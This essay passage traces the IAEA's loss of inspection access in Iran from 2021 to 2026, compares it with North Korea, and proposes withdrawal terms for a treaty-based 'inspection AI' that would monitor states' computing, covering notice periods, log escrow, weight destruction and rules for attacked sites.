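In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections and notifications at all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. At the end of September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. Grossi told the board that by mid-November inspectors had visited many of the sites the bombing had missed (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and that same day Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was over.

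A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli attacks hit nuclear sites again. In June Grossi said an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). Inspectors got into the Bushehr power station in September, but nowhere else. That month the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

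| Stage | What stopped | What the agency could still check |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Access to the recordings, and the extra inspections under the 2015 deal | Uranium stocks and enrichment plants |
| June 2022 | Recording by 27 cameras and two meters | Uranium stocks and enrichment plants, with about 40 other cameras |
| June 2025 | All inspections, at first | Later that year, many of the sites that the bombing had missed |
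| February 2026 | Inspections again | Bushehr, in September |

According to the November 2026 report, the agency cannot say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material are (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The highly enriched uranium is at 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent used in bombs. This makes the earlier gap more serious, because a secret enrichment plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, and the agency has now lost track of both.

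None of this is evidence that Iran has built such a plant. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That is mildly reassuring about the known sites, but it gives little information about places nobody is watching.

Iran argues that it cannot be expected to accept normal inspections while under attack, and in September it called such inspections "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)). It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The United States has offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, a complaint that dates from UNSCOM's time. Grossi says that nothing permits a state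 to suspend its safeguards agreement, and he has promised to protect confidential information.

Iran's fear is reasonable even if every inspector is honest, because a report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. A government that wanted to hide the uranium could cite the same fear. The United States, which had bombed the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany at the agency's board on 19 November in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

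North Korea got rid of its inspectors much faster. In December 2002 it cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested another bomb in May. Other governments knew at once that monitoring had ended, but this did not help them stop the tests. Iran's slower approach preserved useful monitoring of its uranium for four more years. It also let Iran bargain over the same monitoring repeatedly, and no single step before 2025 ended inspection altogether.

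### Terms for leaving an inspection AI

Iran gave eight days' notice in 2021 and one day's notice in 2022. An agreement on an inspection AI could require 90 days' notice. If state B announced on day 0 that it was leaving, the AI would keep running and reporting until day 90. In the last week, both sides would count the processors, hash the declared models and sign a closing inventory, which would give them a starting point if B returned. B could still cut the power on day 1, but doing so would break the agreement.

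B might instead leave the way Iran did, by withholding reports first and disconnecting the cameras later. A would find it hard to say which step justified a response. The agreement could settle this by treating any report or camera feed that is missing for longer than the tolerable gap for that site as notice of withdrawal. A repair visit that the host delays too long should also count. Otherwise the host could let the equipment stop working, as nearly happened in August 2021.

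The logs should be stored in more than one place. Iran could have destroyed the memory cards because they were all on its territory. The parties could encrypt the logs and keep a full copy in each state and another with a third holder, C. With a 2-of-3 key, B alone could neither destroy the records nor block their release. B could still refuse to open them if the key were 2-of-2, but they would be intact if a later government agreed to open them.

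The release condition should also be something the parties to the escrow can bring about themselves. Iran tied the release of the recordings to a decision in Washington, and the agency had to wait for it. A better condition would be a formal accusation about a named site and period, after which C would open only the part of the log that covers them. The parties would need to set a date for destroying the rest.

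The weights need a stricter rule than the cameras did. The IAEA left its cameras in storage at Iranian sites, which was fairly safe because a camera is not a secret. A sealed machine containing the weights could not safely stay in B's territory. Before day 90, both sides should watch the machine's memory being destroyed and keep an encrypted copy under joint custody elsewhere. If B prevents this, A should assume that B has the weights and never rely on that version again.

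If B withdraws, it seems best for the limits on AI to bind both states through day 90 and then lapse for both, unless they agree to continue with human inspectors. If the limits ended on day 0, the two states would start racing each other during the notice period. If the limits still bound A after B had left, A would be foolish to sign. The duty to keep the other side's secrets should have no end date.

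The agreement needs a separate clause for attacks on inspected sites, because Iran and the IAEA have been arguing since 2025 without answering each other's points. The clause could let B exclude people from the state that attacked it and delay visits while the fighting lasts. B would have no right to switch off recording or destroy logs, and inspectors from neutral states would return within a fixed time after a ceasefire. This would not satisfy a government that expects another attack after the next report. The agreement might therefore also keep exact locations in the sealed log and out of the reports, though this would make the reports less useful.

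Human inspectors could replace the AI while it is off, but the IAEA had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, when their information mattered most. Simple recorders with their own power supply could stay behind, but they would not survive a direct hit, and the Karaj camera shows how little a damaged one may prove. Satellites and power-use data could show that a large data centre was busy, but not what it was training.

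Finally, the parties should decide what a state must do when it returns. B could have to hand over its computing and electricity records for the missing period and accept wider inspections until the new baseline is complete. The inspectors must also still be there when the state returns. In November 2022, five months after the cameras came down, the IAEA had pledges of extra funding for its work under the 2015 deal until May 2024. A jointly run AI would need similar funding to keep its engineers employed and its model up to date while nobody was using it.
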